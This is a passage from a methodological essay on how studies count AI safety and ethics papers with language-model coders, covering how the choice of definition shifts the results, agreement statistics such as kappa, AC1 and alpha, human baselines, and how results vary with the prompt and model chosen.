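The share varies from 0.04% to 5.7% depending on the definition, even though the model's labels stay the same. The table only approximates the other definitions. For example, ETO's definition also includes explainability and leaves out theoretical arguments about what fairness means.

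Silva's finding that safety's share of papers grew holds up better under these changes than the finding that safety overtook ethics in 2025. Silva counts 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers that year, so moving just 35 from safety to ethics would reverse the order. Interpretability and the related work on monitoring make up 32.5% of the 2025 safety papers, and without them safety has only about 865 papers, well behind ethics. Excluding them makes the growth in safety's share steeper, however. The share rises from about 0.2% to 4.3%, or roughly 20-fold instead of 13-fold, because interpretability was a larger part of safety in 2020 than in 2025.

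Few safety abstracts mention harm to people, even when interpretability papers are left out. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention such harm, and excluding them raises the share from 11.3% to about 16%, compared with 78% for ethics papers.

### Narrow or broad

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a very broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They acknowledge that many safety researchers talk instead about catastrophic risks from future systems or about safety engineering. But they are asking which concept would be best to have, and they think the broad one is best because it leads people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits and not by arbitrary distinctions.

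*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives more practical reasons, based on a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. If safety means preventing an existential catastrophe, researchers who came to the subject for other reasons may feel excluded. The public may also think that safety is only about such scenarios, and people who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures in general. The review found much work on the problems of current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability.

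The case for a narrow definition depends mainly on the purpose of the count. Silva chose a narrow definition because it matches AI companies' published frameworks, which determine which risks lead a company to act. Silva also wanted to keep ordinary gains in reliability out of the safety count. Almost any improvement to a model makes it more reliable in some way, so counting reliability as safety can make a field that works mostly on performance look focused on safety. A funder looking for neglected risks also needs a narrow definition, because they can't tell from a large total for robustness how much work addresses a risk such as deceptive models.

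A very broad definition also makes some questions impossible to ask. If safety includes everything that aims to reduce harm from AI, most of Silva's ethics papers are safety papers, and asking whether safety has overtaken ethics no longer makes sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who object to drawing such lines, would accept that, but the definition would not help someone who wants to know how money and attention are moving between two groups of researchers.

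Definitions, broad or narrow, are hard to apply to abstracts when they depend on researchers' aims. In 37% of Silva's safety papers, the abstract describes no harm. A coder looking for an aim to reduce harm would have to guess or leave those papers out.

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an older, hand-compiled list, has the same difficulty with a narrow definition. Its compilers wanted work motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. One of them wrote that papers by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, were "very borderline", because the work would have happened without such concerns. Silva traces Roytburg and Miller's broad definition to a research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, so work in that tradition can be typical safety research under one definition and barely qualify under another. The Tracker's developers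 wanted to score papers by their relevance to existential risk, but they found that models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

Papers can be sorted into AI safety and AI ethics by source, without coding their content. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) treated the proceedings of FAccT and AIES as AI ethics, which gave them 1,770 papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier collection and added 1,397 from 35 labs and from individual researchers. They still excluded papers from these safety sources that weren't focused on safety, but they didn't have to decide whether a given paper was safety or ethics.

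This rule works for comparing what the two communities write about, which was the researchers' purpose, but not for counting papers. The near-equal totals, 1,770 and 1,780, reflect how many papers the researchers gathered, not the size of the fields. By Silva's count, about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at the machine learning and language-processing conferences, where a rule based on FAccT and AIES would miss them. Silva also found 63 safety papers at the ethics conferences, most of which the rule would count as ethics.

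### Findings that are true by construction

The definition of safety research can determine what a study finds. Silva's codebook classifies papers about social bias in language models as ethics, unless they study bias mainly as a safety problem, for instance through red-teaming. Silva then reports that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names Black communities. These counts may be low because the codebook had already classified the research on race as ethics.

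Race is a central or substantial topic in 254 papers, and 252 of them are in the ethics class. If fairness and discrimination counted as safety, race-focused papers could make up as much as 6% of safety research instead of 0.1%.

Silva concedes the finding is "partly true by construction" but says the argument doesn't depend on it. Silva examines where race research falls under the prevailing definition of safety, and leaves open whether it should fall there. Silva also offers three measurements meant to be independent of a paper's class.

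The share of safety papers that mention race is one of these, but it depends on which papers the codebook classifies as safety, because it counts only those papers. Changing the codebook's rule for bias would therefore change the share.

The vocabulary that abstracts use for racial harm is a better test. For each of the 254 race-focused papers, the model recorded whether the abstract describes the harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither. Only 3 abstracts used safety language, with or without ethics language. The model judged the vocabulary separately from the class, but its prompt included the paper's class and the definitions of all the classes, which may have biased it toward the vocabulary that fits the class. Searching the abstracts for a fixed list of safety words would be cruder but would avoid that problem.

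The place of publication depends least on the codebook. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the 254 race-focused papers, although they account for only 2.5% of the corpus, while the four machine learning conferences published only 30. The model looked for race only in papers classed as ethics or safety, so any race-focused papers in the other two classes are missing, but it would take many of them to change the pattern. This measurement shows that race research and safety research mostly appear at different conferences, which is a weaker claim than that safety research ignores race.

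Silva's best evidence comes from evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, one of the codebook's safety topics. The topic's definition covers biased and unfair outputs, so papers about racial bias could have been included, but race is not a central or substantial topic in any of its 91 papers.

Silva also stated in advance which results would contradict each expectation. This is good practice, but it helps only if the codebook allows those results. A reader can check by imagining a paper that would count against the finding and working out which label it would receive. If the rules would never label such a paper as counterevidence, the finding reflects the coding rules more than the literature.

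The same check applies to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that safety research mostly anticipates risks from future capabilities, while ethics research deals with injustice and tangible harm. Their list of safety labs includes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which all exist to work on future risks. Including these labs made the contrast larger, though it may well be real.

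### Making a definition usable

Good rules make clear which definition the coder is using and help different coders apply it the same way, but no set of rules will settle which definition is right.

A one-sentence definition leaves many papers hard to classify, so codebooks add boundary cases, and the most useful ones come in pairs. ETO's definition excludes an article arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than its rivals and that AI developers should therefore favor it, but includes an article on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values. Both articles concern utilitarianism and AI, so the pair clarifies what ETO means by research that bears directly on safe deployment. Similarly, Roytburg and Miller's prompt counts a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content as safety, but not one that protects a system from traditional cyberattacks.

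A main-focus rule excludes papers that only touch on safety. ETO requires safety to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. Roytburg and Miller classify a paper by its primary contribution. Silva accepts a paper if safety is at least an equal goal, so a paper that presents a new training method and gives equal weight to performance and safety would meet Silva's rule but could fail the other two.

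Graded scales record more information than yes-or-no labels, and they let readers move the threshold for counting a paper. Silva scored each paper from 1 to 3 for how central the concern was, and the Tracker's developers used a seven-point scale. Counting every paper that Silva's screen kept gives a safety share of 4.6%, while requiring a score of at least 2 gives 3.1%. But coders often disagree about degrees. In Silva's comparison of two models, the models agreed least on whether the concern was a side note or an equal goal.

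Tie-break rules for doubtful papers can raise or lower the count. Silva's screen kept doubtful papers for a second pass, whereas ETO excludes unclear articles. ETO's classifier has no second pass, so a generous rule would inflate its count. Roytburg and Miller's prompt has no tie-break rule and asks only for a confidence score, so the coding of doubtful papers depends on the model's own tendencies.

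Piloting means trying the rules on real papers before the full run. ETO had the center's analysts label articles with a draft definition, which it revised over several rounds. It then used keywords and other simple rules to produce approximate labels for a larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on those. The Tracker's developers also revised their prompt repeatedly, until they considered its classifications fair by their own criteria. Revising a codebook is normal, but each round brings the labels closer to what its writers already believe. They should therefore test the final version on papers not used in the revisions, and publish the rules so others can see their decisions. The Tracker's developers, who call the boundary with neighboring classes "inherently fuzzy", published their full rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper.

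None of these steps removes the choice between a narrow and a broad definition, so a study is most informative if it reports the share under both. Silva suggests that readers who prefer a broader definition add the reliability class to the safety class, but together these classes contain only 58% of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller's data label as safety. Merging classes from one codebook doesn't reproduce another, because each codebook has its own boundary cases and its own rule about focus. A fairer comparison would apply both complete codebooks to the same papers with the same model. At current prices, a second run over titles and abstracts costs little compared with collecting the papers.

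## Measuring agreement with human coders

Even with a clear codebook, a model may apply the rules differently from a person. Researchers test for this by having people code some of the same papers and reporting how often the labels match. The result depends heavily on the measure of agreement and on how the people coded the papers.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Two coders who assign labels at random will still agree on many papers. If each labels a random 10% of papers "safety", both will choose "safety" for 1% of papers and "not safety" for 81%, so they will agree on 82%.

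Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is how much the coders agreed beyond chance, divided by the most they could have agreed beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it.

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. In the earlier example of 100 papers, the model assigned the label to 26 papers, and 20 truly had it. Two coders labeling at random at those rates would both assign the label to 5.2% of papers (0.26 × 0.20) and both withhold it from 59.2% (0.74 × 0.80), so they would agree on 64.4%. The observed agreement was 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.72.

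Silva's study shows how much the correction can matter. Silva had a second model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, label a sample of the papers. Gemma is from a different family than the study's DeepSeek models. The sample included all 254 papers that focus on race, which overrepresented them, so Silva weighted the results to match the full set. On two of the labels, the models agreed on 85% of papers.

| Label | Raw agreement | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
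|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | about 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Safety or ethics is at least an equal goal | 85% | about 72% | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Of the papers that stayed in the study, 55% mention harm to people, so chance agreement on the harm label is about 50%. Actual agreement was 35 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.70. The goal label decides whether a paper stays in the study, and the study's model passed 77% of the papers it read. Coders who say yes to most papers will often agree by chance, so chance agreement on this label is higher, at about 72%. The models' agreement was 13 points above chance out of a possible 28, which gives a kappa of 0.46.

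These figures also imply that the second model passed more papers than the study's model. If both had passed 77%, chance agreement would be about 65%. It was 72%, so the second model must have passed about 91%. Out of every 100 papers, the second model alone passed 14 or 15, and the study's model alone passed at most one. If Silva had used the second model, about 7,600 papers would have stayed in the study instead of 6,408. A kappa of 0.46 could also come from disagreements that go both ways and leave the total unchanged, so researchers who report a percentage should give each coder's percentage as well as the kappa.

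### When one label dominates

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this behaviour of kappa in 1990 as a paradox: two coders can agree almost all the time and still have a low kappa. A coder that is right on 90% of the papers with a label and 90% of the papers without it has a kappa of 0.80 if half of all papers have the label, 0.72 if 20% do, and only 0.24 if 2% do. The coder's error rates are the same each time, so kappas from studies with very different label frequencies aren't comparable. Still, the 0.24 is a useful warning, because at that frequency fewer than one in six of the papers the coder labels would truly have the label.

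The statistician Kilem Gwet published AC1 in 2008. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that coders guess only on papers they find hard, and that a very lopsided split between labels means few papers are hard. For a yes-or-no label, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average of the two coders' "yes" rates. This is never more than 50%, and it shrinks as the label becomes very common or very rare. For the goal label, p is about 0.84, so chance agreement is about 27% and AC1 is 0.79. For the harm label, p is close to one half, so AC1 and kappa come out the same.

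AC1 can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 2% of papers have a label and a model never assigns it. The model's labels match the reference labels on 98% of papers, but it misses every paper that has the label. Its AC1 is 0.98 and its kappa is 0.

This matters for Silva's finding that only 3 of the 254 race-focused abstracts describe the harm in the language of safety. Both models considered 245 of these papers race-focused, and they agreed on which language the abstract uses for 96% of them, with an AC1 of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.46. Both chose ethics language for 230 papers, but they agreed on only about four of the other 15. The finding is about those few papers, so kappa is the better guide. An author of the study read the 11 disputed abstracts and sided with the study's model every time, which makes the count more credible.

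Cohen's kappa compares two coders who have both coded every paper. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two coders, and when each person codes only some of the papers. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can treat large disagreements as worse than small ones. On Silva's 1-to-3 scale for how central a concern is, a 1 against a 3 could count for more than a 2 against a 3. Like kappa, alpha falls when one label dominates. It would be about 0.44 for Silva's goal label.

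Kappa can't measure agreement when one coder gives every paper the same label, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. The study's model had labelled all 254 papers in the race-focused subset as race-focused, so for that subset Silva reports raw agreement and AC1 instead of kappa. Both are 0.96.

Kappa is the usual measure when two coders assign unordered labels, and AC1 is a useful addition when one label is much more common than the others. Alpha suits larger groups of coders and ordered scales. For yes-or-no labels, researchers can also publish the four counts (both yes, both no, and each kind of disagreement) so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

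### How high is high enough

Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary.

The coder in the example above would drop from substantial to fair agreement as its label became rarer, even if its error rates stayed the same. Silva's 0.46 counts as moderate, but its 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.61 extends from fair to the bottom of substantial. The agreement a study needs also depends on what it claims. A kappa of 0.65 may be enough to show that a topic has grown tenfold, but not to show which of two topics is larger when they differ by a few percent. A minimum value is more useful if researchers report when they fall short of it, as Gringras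 and Salahshoor did.

High average agreement across several labels can hide low agreement on one of them. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) sorted all 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language processing into six topics, allowing more than one per paper. One author and two models coded the titles and abstracts separately. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the author on 92.2% of all decisions, but its kappa ranged from 0.89 for fairness to 0.53 for machine ethics and safety. Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 reached 0.51 on that safety topic.

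The final count for the workshop has 20 papers on machine ethics and safety. If the author and Sonnet 5 had each chosen 20, a kappa of 0.53 would mean they agreed on only about 12. Anyone who wants to know how many papers are about safety needs the agreement on that label rather than the 92.2%.

### The human baseline

Agreement between human coders on the same task is a better standard for judging a model than a fixed scale. If two trained people reach a kappa of 0.5 with the same codebook, nobody should expect a model to reach 0.9 with either of them.

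Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *Unmitigated?*, a study of which AI risks the world's largest companies acknowledge in public documents. GPT-5.2 judged whether passages from these documents acknowledged a risk, and people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual people, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between people.

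The model and the human coders also recorded which of 24 risks each passage mentioned. Saeri and colleagues compared these lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of risks both coders named divided by the number at least one named. Average similarity ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two people.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose half of the passages acknowledge a risk, and two people each code 85% of passages correctly, with unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 74.5% of passages, which is a kappa of 0.49. A model that codes 95% correctly, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, will agree with each person on 81.5%, which is a kappa of 0.63.

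But the same pattern would appear if the model made the mistakes people tend to make. The codebook in this study excludes general statements about risk that a company doesn't link to AI, such as a mention of "privacy concerns". If most people and the model overlooked that rule, they would agree with each other and all be wrong. The results of Saeri and colleagues show that the model could stand in for one of their coders on this task, but not how often the model was right.

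In other tasks, models fall far short of the human baseline. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), two researchers and two models, ChatGPT and Claude, rated 280 papers from one to three stars for their relevance to a review of how food systems become more sustainable. The researchers' kappa with each other was 0.31. One researcher's kappa with ChatGPT was −0.008, and the other's with Claude was 0.172. Only six papers were on both the researchers' and Claude's lists of the 31 most relevant. Two random selections of 31 would share three or four on average.

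These ratings show that neither model could replace the researchers in this project. They don't show that the models chose badly, because the researchers agreed only weakly with each other, which left little common standard for a model to meet. The team also knew the subject from its own 600 case studies and valued originality, which is hard to convey in a prompt. The measure may also have made the models look worse. Kappa in its usual form counts two stars versus three stars as a complete disagreement, so an alpha for ordered scales would have been more informative.

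A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other on a whole task, but less on part of it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, to search a database of AI incidents for cases such as injuries involving self-driving vehicles. A record counted only if both the subject and the harmful event matched the question. On this combined decision for vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and people and 0.56 among the people. On the harmful event alone, it was 0.51 between the model and people and 0.80 among the people. Only three people coded the vehicle records, so each average comes from three pairs of coders.

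### Tests for replacing a human coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that researchers have had no established rule for using a score to decide whether a model can replace a person. Their test requires at least three people to label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining people.

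Suppose human coders A and B and the model label a paper as safety, but C does not. When C is left out, the model matches both A and B while C matches neither, so the model does better than C. When A is left out, B and C disagree, so the model and A each match one of them and tie.

Doing this for every paper gives two rates for each person: how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a small allowance, which reflects the model's lower cost. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for making several comparisons at once. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

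The test requires the same people to label every item in the sample, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but these can come from anyone. It calculates alpha for the human labels, replaces one randomly chosen human label on each item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times on random draws from the items.

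The model passes if alpha almost never falls by more than a set margin. By default the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. For instance, if people reach an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so alpha may fall by 0.03, to 0.67. Omar, Dror and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, and they recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 47% when each model used its best prompting technique. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so researchers who code papers can't rely on a model's success at other kinds of labelling and need to test it on their own papers and labels.

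Both tests use the human coders' shared judgment as the standard, so they can't detect mistakes the model shares with them. A model can also pass and still give an inaccurate percentage, because a few mistakes in the same direction can raise or lower the count while staying within the margin. Few studies of AI papers have enough human coders for either test. Silva and Gupta relied on one author's labels, as did Mohanty and colleagues, and Roytburg and Miller had two coders.

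### Using a second model as the check

Because human coding is slow, some researchers compare two models instead. On a yes-or-no label, every disagreement means that one of the models is wrong, so if they disagree on 15% of papers, their error rates must add up to at least 15%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rates are low, because the models may make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right on 90% of papers will agree on 82% if their mistakes are unrelated, and on all of them if their mistakes are the same.

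Models from the same family are more likely to make the same judgments. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied language models that score other models' answers, using five open-weight models that scored identical material. After Anand adjusted for how each model used the scale, models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family. Scoring answers is a different task from coding papers, but the result suggests that a second model from the same family is a weak check on the first.

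Silva chose a second model from another family, but gave it the same prompts, titles and abstracts as the first. A misleading rule in the codebook would have influenced both models. The second model also received the class, ethics or safety, that the first had assigned to each paper, so their 96% agreement on the language used for racial harm can't show whether knowing the class influenced their choices. The comparison of 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's labels was more independent, though the codebooks also differed.

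### Checking only the disagreements

In Silva's study, one author checked which model was right by reading all 124 sampled papers on which the two models disagreed about a label that the findings rely on. The models disagreed on 131 such labels.

| Label | Disputed labels | Author agreed with the study's model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop at screening | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Safety or ethics is at least an equal goal | 34 | 29 (85%) |
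| Mentions harm to people | 32 | 25 (78%) |
| Focuses on race | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Names Black communities | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Language used for racial harm | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| All | 131 | 96 (73%) |

Silva warns against treating the 73% as the model's overall accuracy. The disputed papers are the hard ones, so the model is probably less accurate on them than on the rest. But Silva did not read the papers on which the models agreed, so nobody knows how many of those they coded wrongly.

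For the harm label, the models disagreed on about 15% of papers. The author found the study's model wrong in 22% of these disagreements, or about 3% of all papers. That model was about 97% accurate if the models were right on every paper they agreed about, but about 88% accurate if both were wrong on a tenth of those papers. The author's check of the disagreements is consistent with either figure.

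The 73% also depends on the second model. If Silva had chosen a worse one, it would have been wrong in more of the disputes, and the study's model would have looked better with the same labels. The reverse happened in the screening row, where the second model was right in 18 of the 30 disputes.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues limited their human review in a similar way. The author who had coded all 144 papers reconsidered only the 57 on which the author and the two models did not fully agree. This could correct mistakes in those papers, but any mistake that all three coders shared stayed in the final labels. The team calculated its kappas from the labels before this review. Calculating them afterwards would have counted each label the author changed to match a model's as agreement.

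Reading the disagreements is still a good use of an author's time, because it finds many mistakes with little effort and shows what the mistakes have in common. To estimate accuracy, the author would also have to code a random sample of the papers on which the models agreed.

### Blind and assisted coding

A person who sees the model's label first may accept it in doubtful cases, especially if the model gives a plausible reason. Measured agreement will then be higher than if the person had coded the paper alone. None of the studies here had people code the same papers with and without the model's answers, so they can't show how large this effect is.

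Human coders can be exposed to a model's output in ways that are easy to overlook. In the food systems review, researchers rated the less promising papers from the abstract and a summary written by a language model, and read further only in the more promising ones. Their ratings were therefore not fully independent of AI, although they still agreed very little with the models' ratings. Silva settled the disputes but doesn't say whether the two models' labels were visible at the time.

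Mengesha and colleagues gave their raters a shuffled sample without the model's labels. But one of four people agreed perfectly with the model on incidents involving chatbots, which no other pair of coders did, and the researchers suspect that this person may have seen the labels. The model's average kappa with people on that question was 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the people. If the 0.81 includes this person, the model's average with the other three is about 0.75, which is still higher than the average among the people.

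Assisted coding is a reasonable way to produce the final labels. Saeri and colleagues had people code the 500 test passages independently and used those labels to measure the model. A person then reviewed the model's classifications for each company and risk, along with the quotations it chose as evidence, and decided whether the company had acknowledged the risk. This review can remove a risk the model wrongly assigned but is less likely to find one the model missed.

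Anand's audit of 628 papers that test AI systems with model judges shows why a small sample coded blind by humans is useful. The audit examined what the papers disclose, such as whether the researchers ran an evaluation more than once. Two models from different families coded a sample of the papers, using independently worded prompts. Their kappa for repeated runs was only 0.47, and one model found repeated runs in about 15% of papers while the other found them in 29%. Without human labels, Anand could only report that range.

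A person then coded 30 papers without seeing the models' answers or supporting quotations. The person agreed with the main coding model on 88% of answers across all the questions, a kappa of 0.73. The person found repeated runs in five of the 30 papers, and the model found them in six. They disagreed on one paper, for a kappa of 0.89. Anand concluded that the other model had been wrong and reported the lower figure.

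A sample of thirty papers is large enough to identify a very inaccurate coder, but too small to measure a good coder's agreement precisely. One more disagreement about repeated runs would have lowered the kappa from 0.89 to about 0.78. The sample also can't settle a question when people and models interpret the coding rules differently. Anand asked whether papers name the exact version of the judging model, and the person said yes for 73% of the papers and the model for 53%. The person had accepted less specific descriptions. Anand left the result as a range, since choosing between the two figures would have required a stricter definition in the codebook.

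## How far the result depends on the prompt and the model

A test of agreement covers one coder, meaning one model version with one prompt. The researcher could often have chosen another prompt or model for equally good reasons, and researchers who have tried many combinations found that results can differ a great deal.

### The largest test

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. The texts included tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers, and all already had human labels. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

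The team wanted to know whether researchers would reach the same conclusions with these labels as with the human labels. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. They tested each hypothesis with a regression on the human labels, then repeated it with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. A combination gave a wrong conclusion if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or showed that difference in the opposite direction.

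The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%, hardly better than the 53% expected from random labels. GPT-4o had the lowest rate. Its labels showed a difference for 26% of the hypotheses where none existed, missed 32% of the real differences, and reversed the direction of another 4%. The rate of wrong conclusions also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for classifying political ideology with some models.

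Accurate labels only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when a model makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. Suppose that 10% of papers have some label in both 2020 and 2025, and that a model never applies the label to a paper that lacks it. The model finds 90% of the labelled papers from 2020 but only 70% of those from 2025, because the vocabulary has changed. The reported share falls from 9% to 7%, although the true share is the same. With 100 papers per year, this difference would be well within sampling error. With 10,000 per year, it would be more than five times its standard error and would look like a real change.

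Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this with medical records. The true effect of a drug on side effects was 1.0. A coder that was 85% accurate and made its mistakes at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Two coders that were about 94% accurate but made most of their mistakes in one group of patients gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

### Why prompts matter but explain so little

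Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed by choosing among the models and prompts. They could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. However, they report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and that the accuracy of the labels accounts for about 8%.

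The 94.4% and the variance figures measure different things. The 94.4% is the chance that at least one of the roughly 90 to 126 combinations per task goes wrong. If each goes wrong about a quarter of the time, at least one error is to be expected. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. The variance figures concern whether one kind of prompt is reliably safer than another. Even if none is, someone who tries a hundred combinations and chooses which one to report will nearly always have a wrong result to choose from.

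The analysis of variance also understates the effect of prompts. It included only whether a prompt had examples and whether it was detailed, so it doesn't show the effect of rewording a prompt. It treated accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt made the labels more accurate, the analysis attributed the effect to accuracy, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages are shares of the variation that the analysis could explain, which was only 15% of the total. Most of the explained variation came from whether there was a significant difference to find, the task, and how close the result was to the significance threshold.

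A careful prompt is worth writing, but it can't guarantee that the conclusion is correct. Readers can't tell from a published prompt how many other prompts the researcher tried.

### A hundred human labels

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small sample of human labels to reduce the risk. The methods differed in how they picked texts for people to label (at random, where the model had low confidence, or where errors were predicted), how they used the labels, and how they chose the model.

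Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false differences in about 10% of cases. Adding the human labels to the model's labels without correction gave false differences in 30% to 38%. Baumann and colleagues sum this up as 100 human labels beating 100,000 model labels, although they used at most 10,000 texts per task. This happens because, as in the earlier example of the two years, using more texts reduces random error but also makes differences caused by a model's uneven mistakes look more significant.

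A small human-labeled sample misses many real differences. So do statistical corrections, which use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's bias. One correction reduced false differences to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, but the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Strong models still helped when researchers could label only very few texts. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample lowered the rate of wrong conclusions by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

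High agreement among the human coders didn't predict a low risk, and neither did passing the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model can stand in for a human coder.

### Replications and replies from 2026

These results come from regressions on social science texts and from models that are now old. Baumann and colleagues also limited each answer to 20 tokens (about 15 words), too few for the models to reason before answering. Current models usually can reason first, and Silva allowed this for the detailed coding.

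Newer work confirms that the choice of model can change a result. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools, in which trained raters had scored the pupils' essays. The original effect on social studies essays was 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays instead, all eight sets of scores still showed that the programme worked, but with a smaller effect, from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores didn't come closest to the original effect. Yang and Wang also reanalysed a study of economic news on Russian state television. With some models, the reanalysis reproduced the original finding that the news credits officials for good developments, while with others it suggested that the news blames them for bad ones.

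Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, object to treating human labels as the truth. They had 13 models and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks. On the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average Krippendorff's alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the human coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

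The models disagreed with one another mainly on the texts that human coders also disagreed on, and small changes to the prompt affected the coding of those texts more. In one study, the team rewrote an unclear codebook with better definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that, although two small older models got worse. Clear rules mattered much more than prompting techniques such as assigning the model a role.

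This reply answers only part of the concern. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts, and a model can agree well with people and still distort a comparison. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so ambiguous texts can't account for all the wrong conclusions. But more than a third of their tasks had only one human label per text, and ambiguity may explain some of the errors there. The human coders in the newer study were its three authors, who had not trained together, so they probably agreed less than a trained team would have.

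Another test from 2026 is closer to a count of papers. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked 20 models from August 2025 to May 2026 which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had chatbots that could write them, so they treat 0% as the right answer. They tried 11 configurations, varying the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of reviews per prompt. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of reviews each one labelled as AI-written.

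| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to consider evidence of AI | Favourable framing and rules for unclear cases | High temperature | Ten reviews per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 6 | 1 | no valid result | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

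No configuration was bad for every model, and most models did well with most configurations. The five models released between mid-April and late May 2026 never went above 2%. Models may be growing less sensitive to the choice of configuration, at least on this task.

In a second task, the models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the later day should have come out lower half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted any result of 53% or more as a false effect, and 44 combinations reached it. But with 100 pairs, a result that high would occur by chance about three times in ten. Only two combinations, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the 59% needed for statistical significance. Baumann and colleagues' results would suggest far more, although with only 100 pairs a model needs a strong bias to produce a significant result.

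### Choices in coding papers

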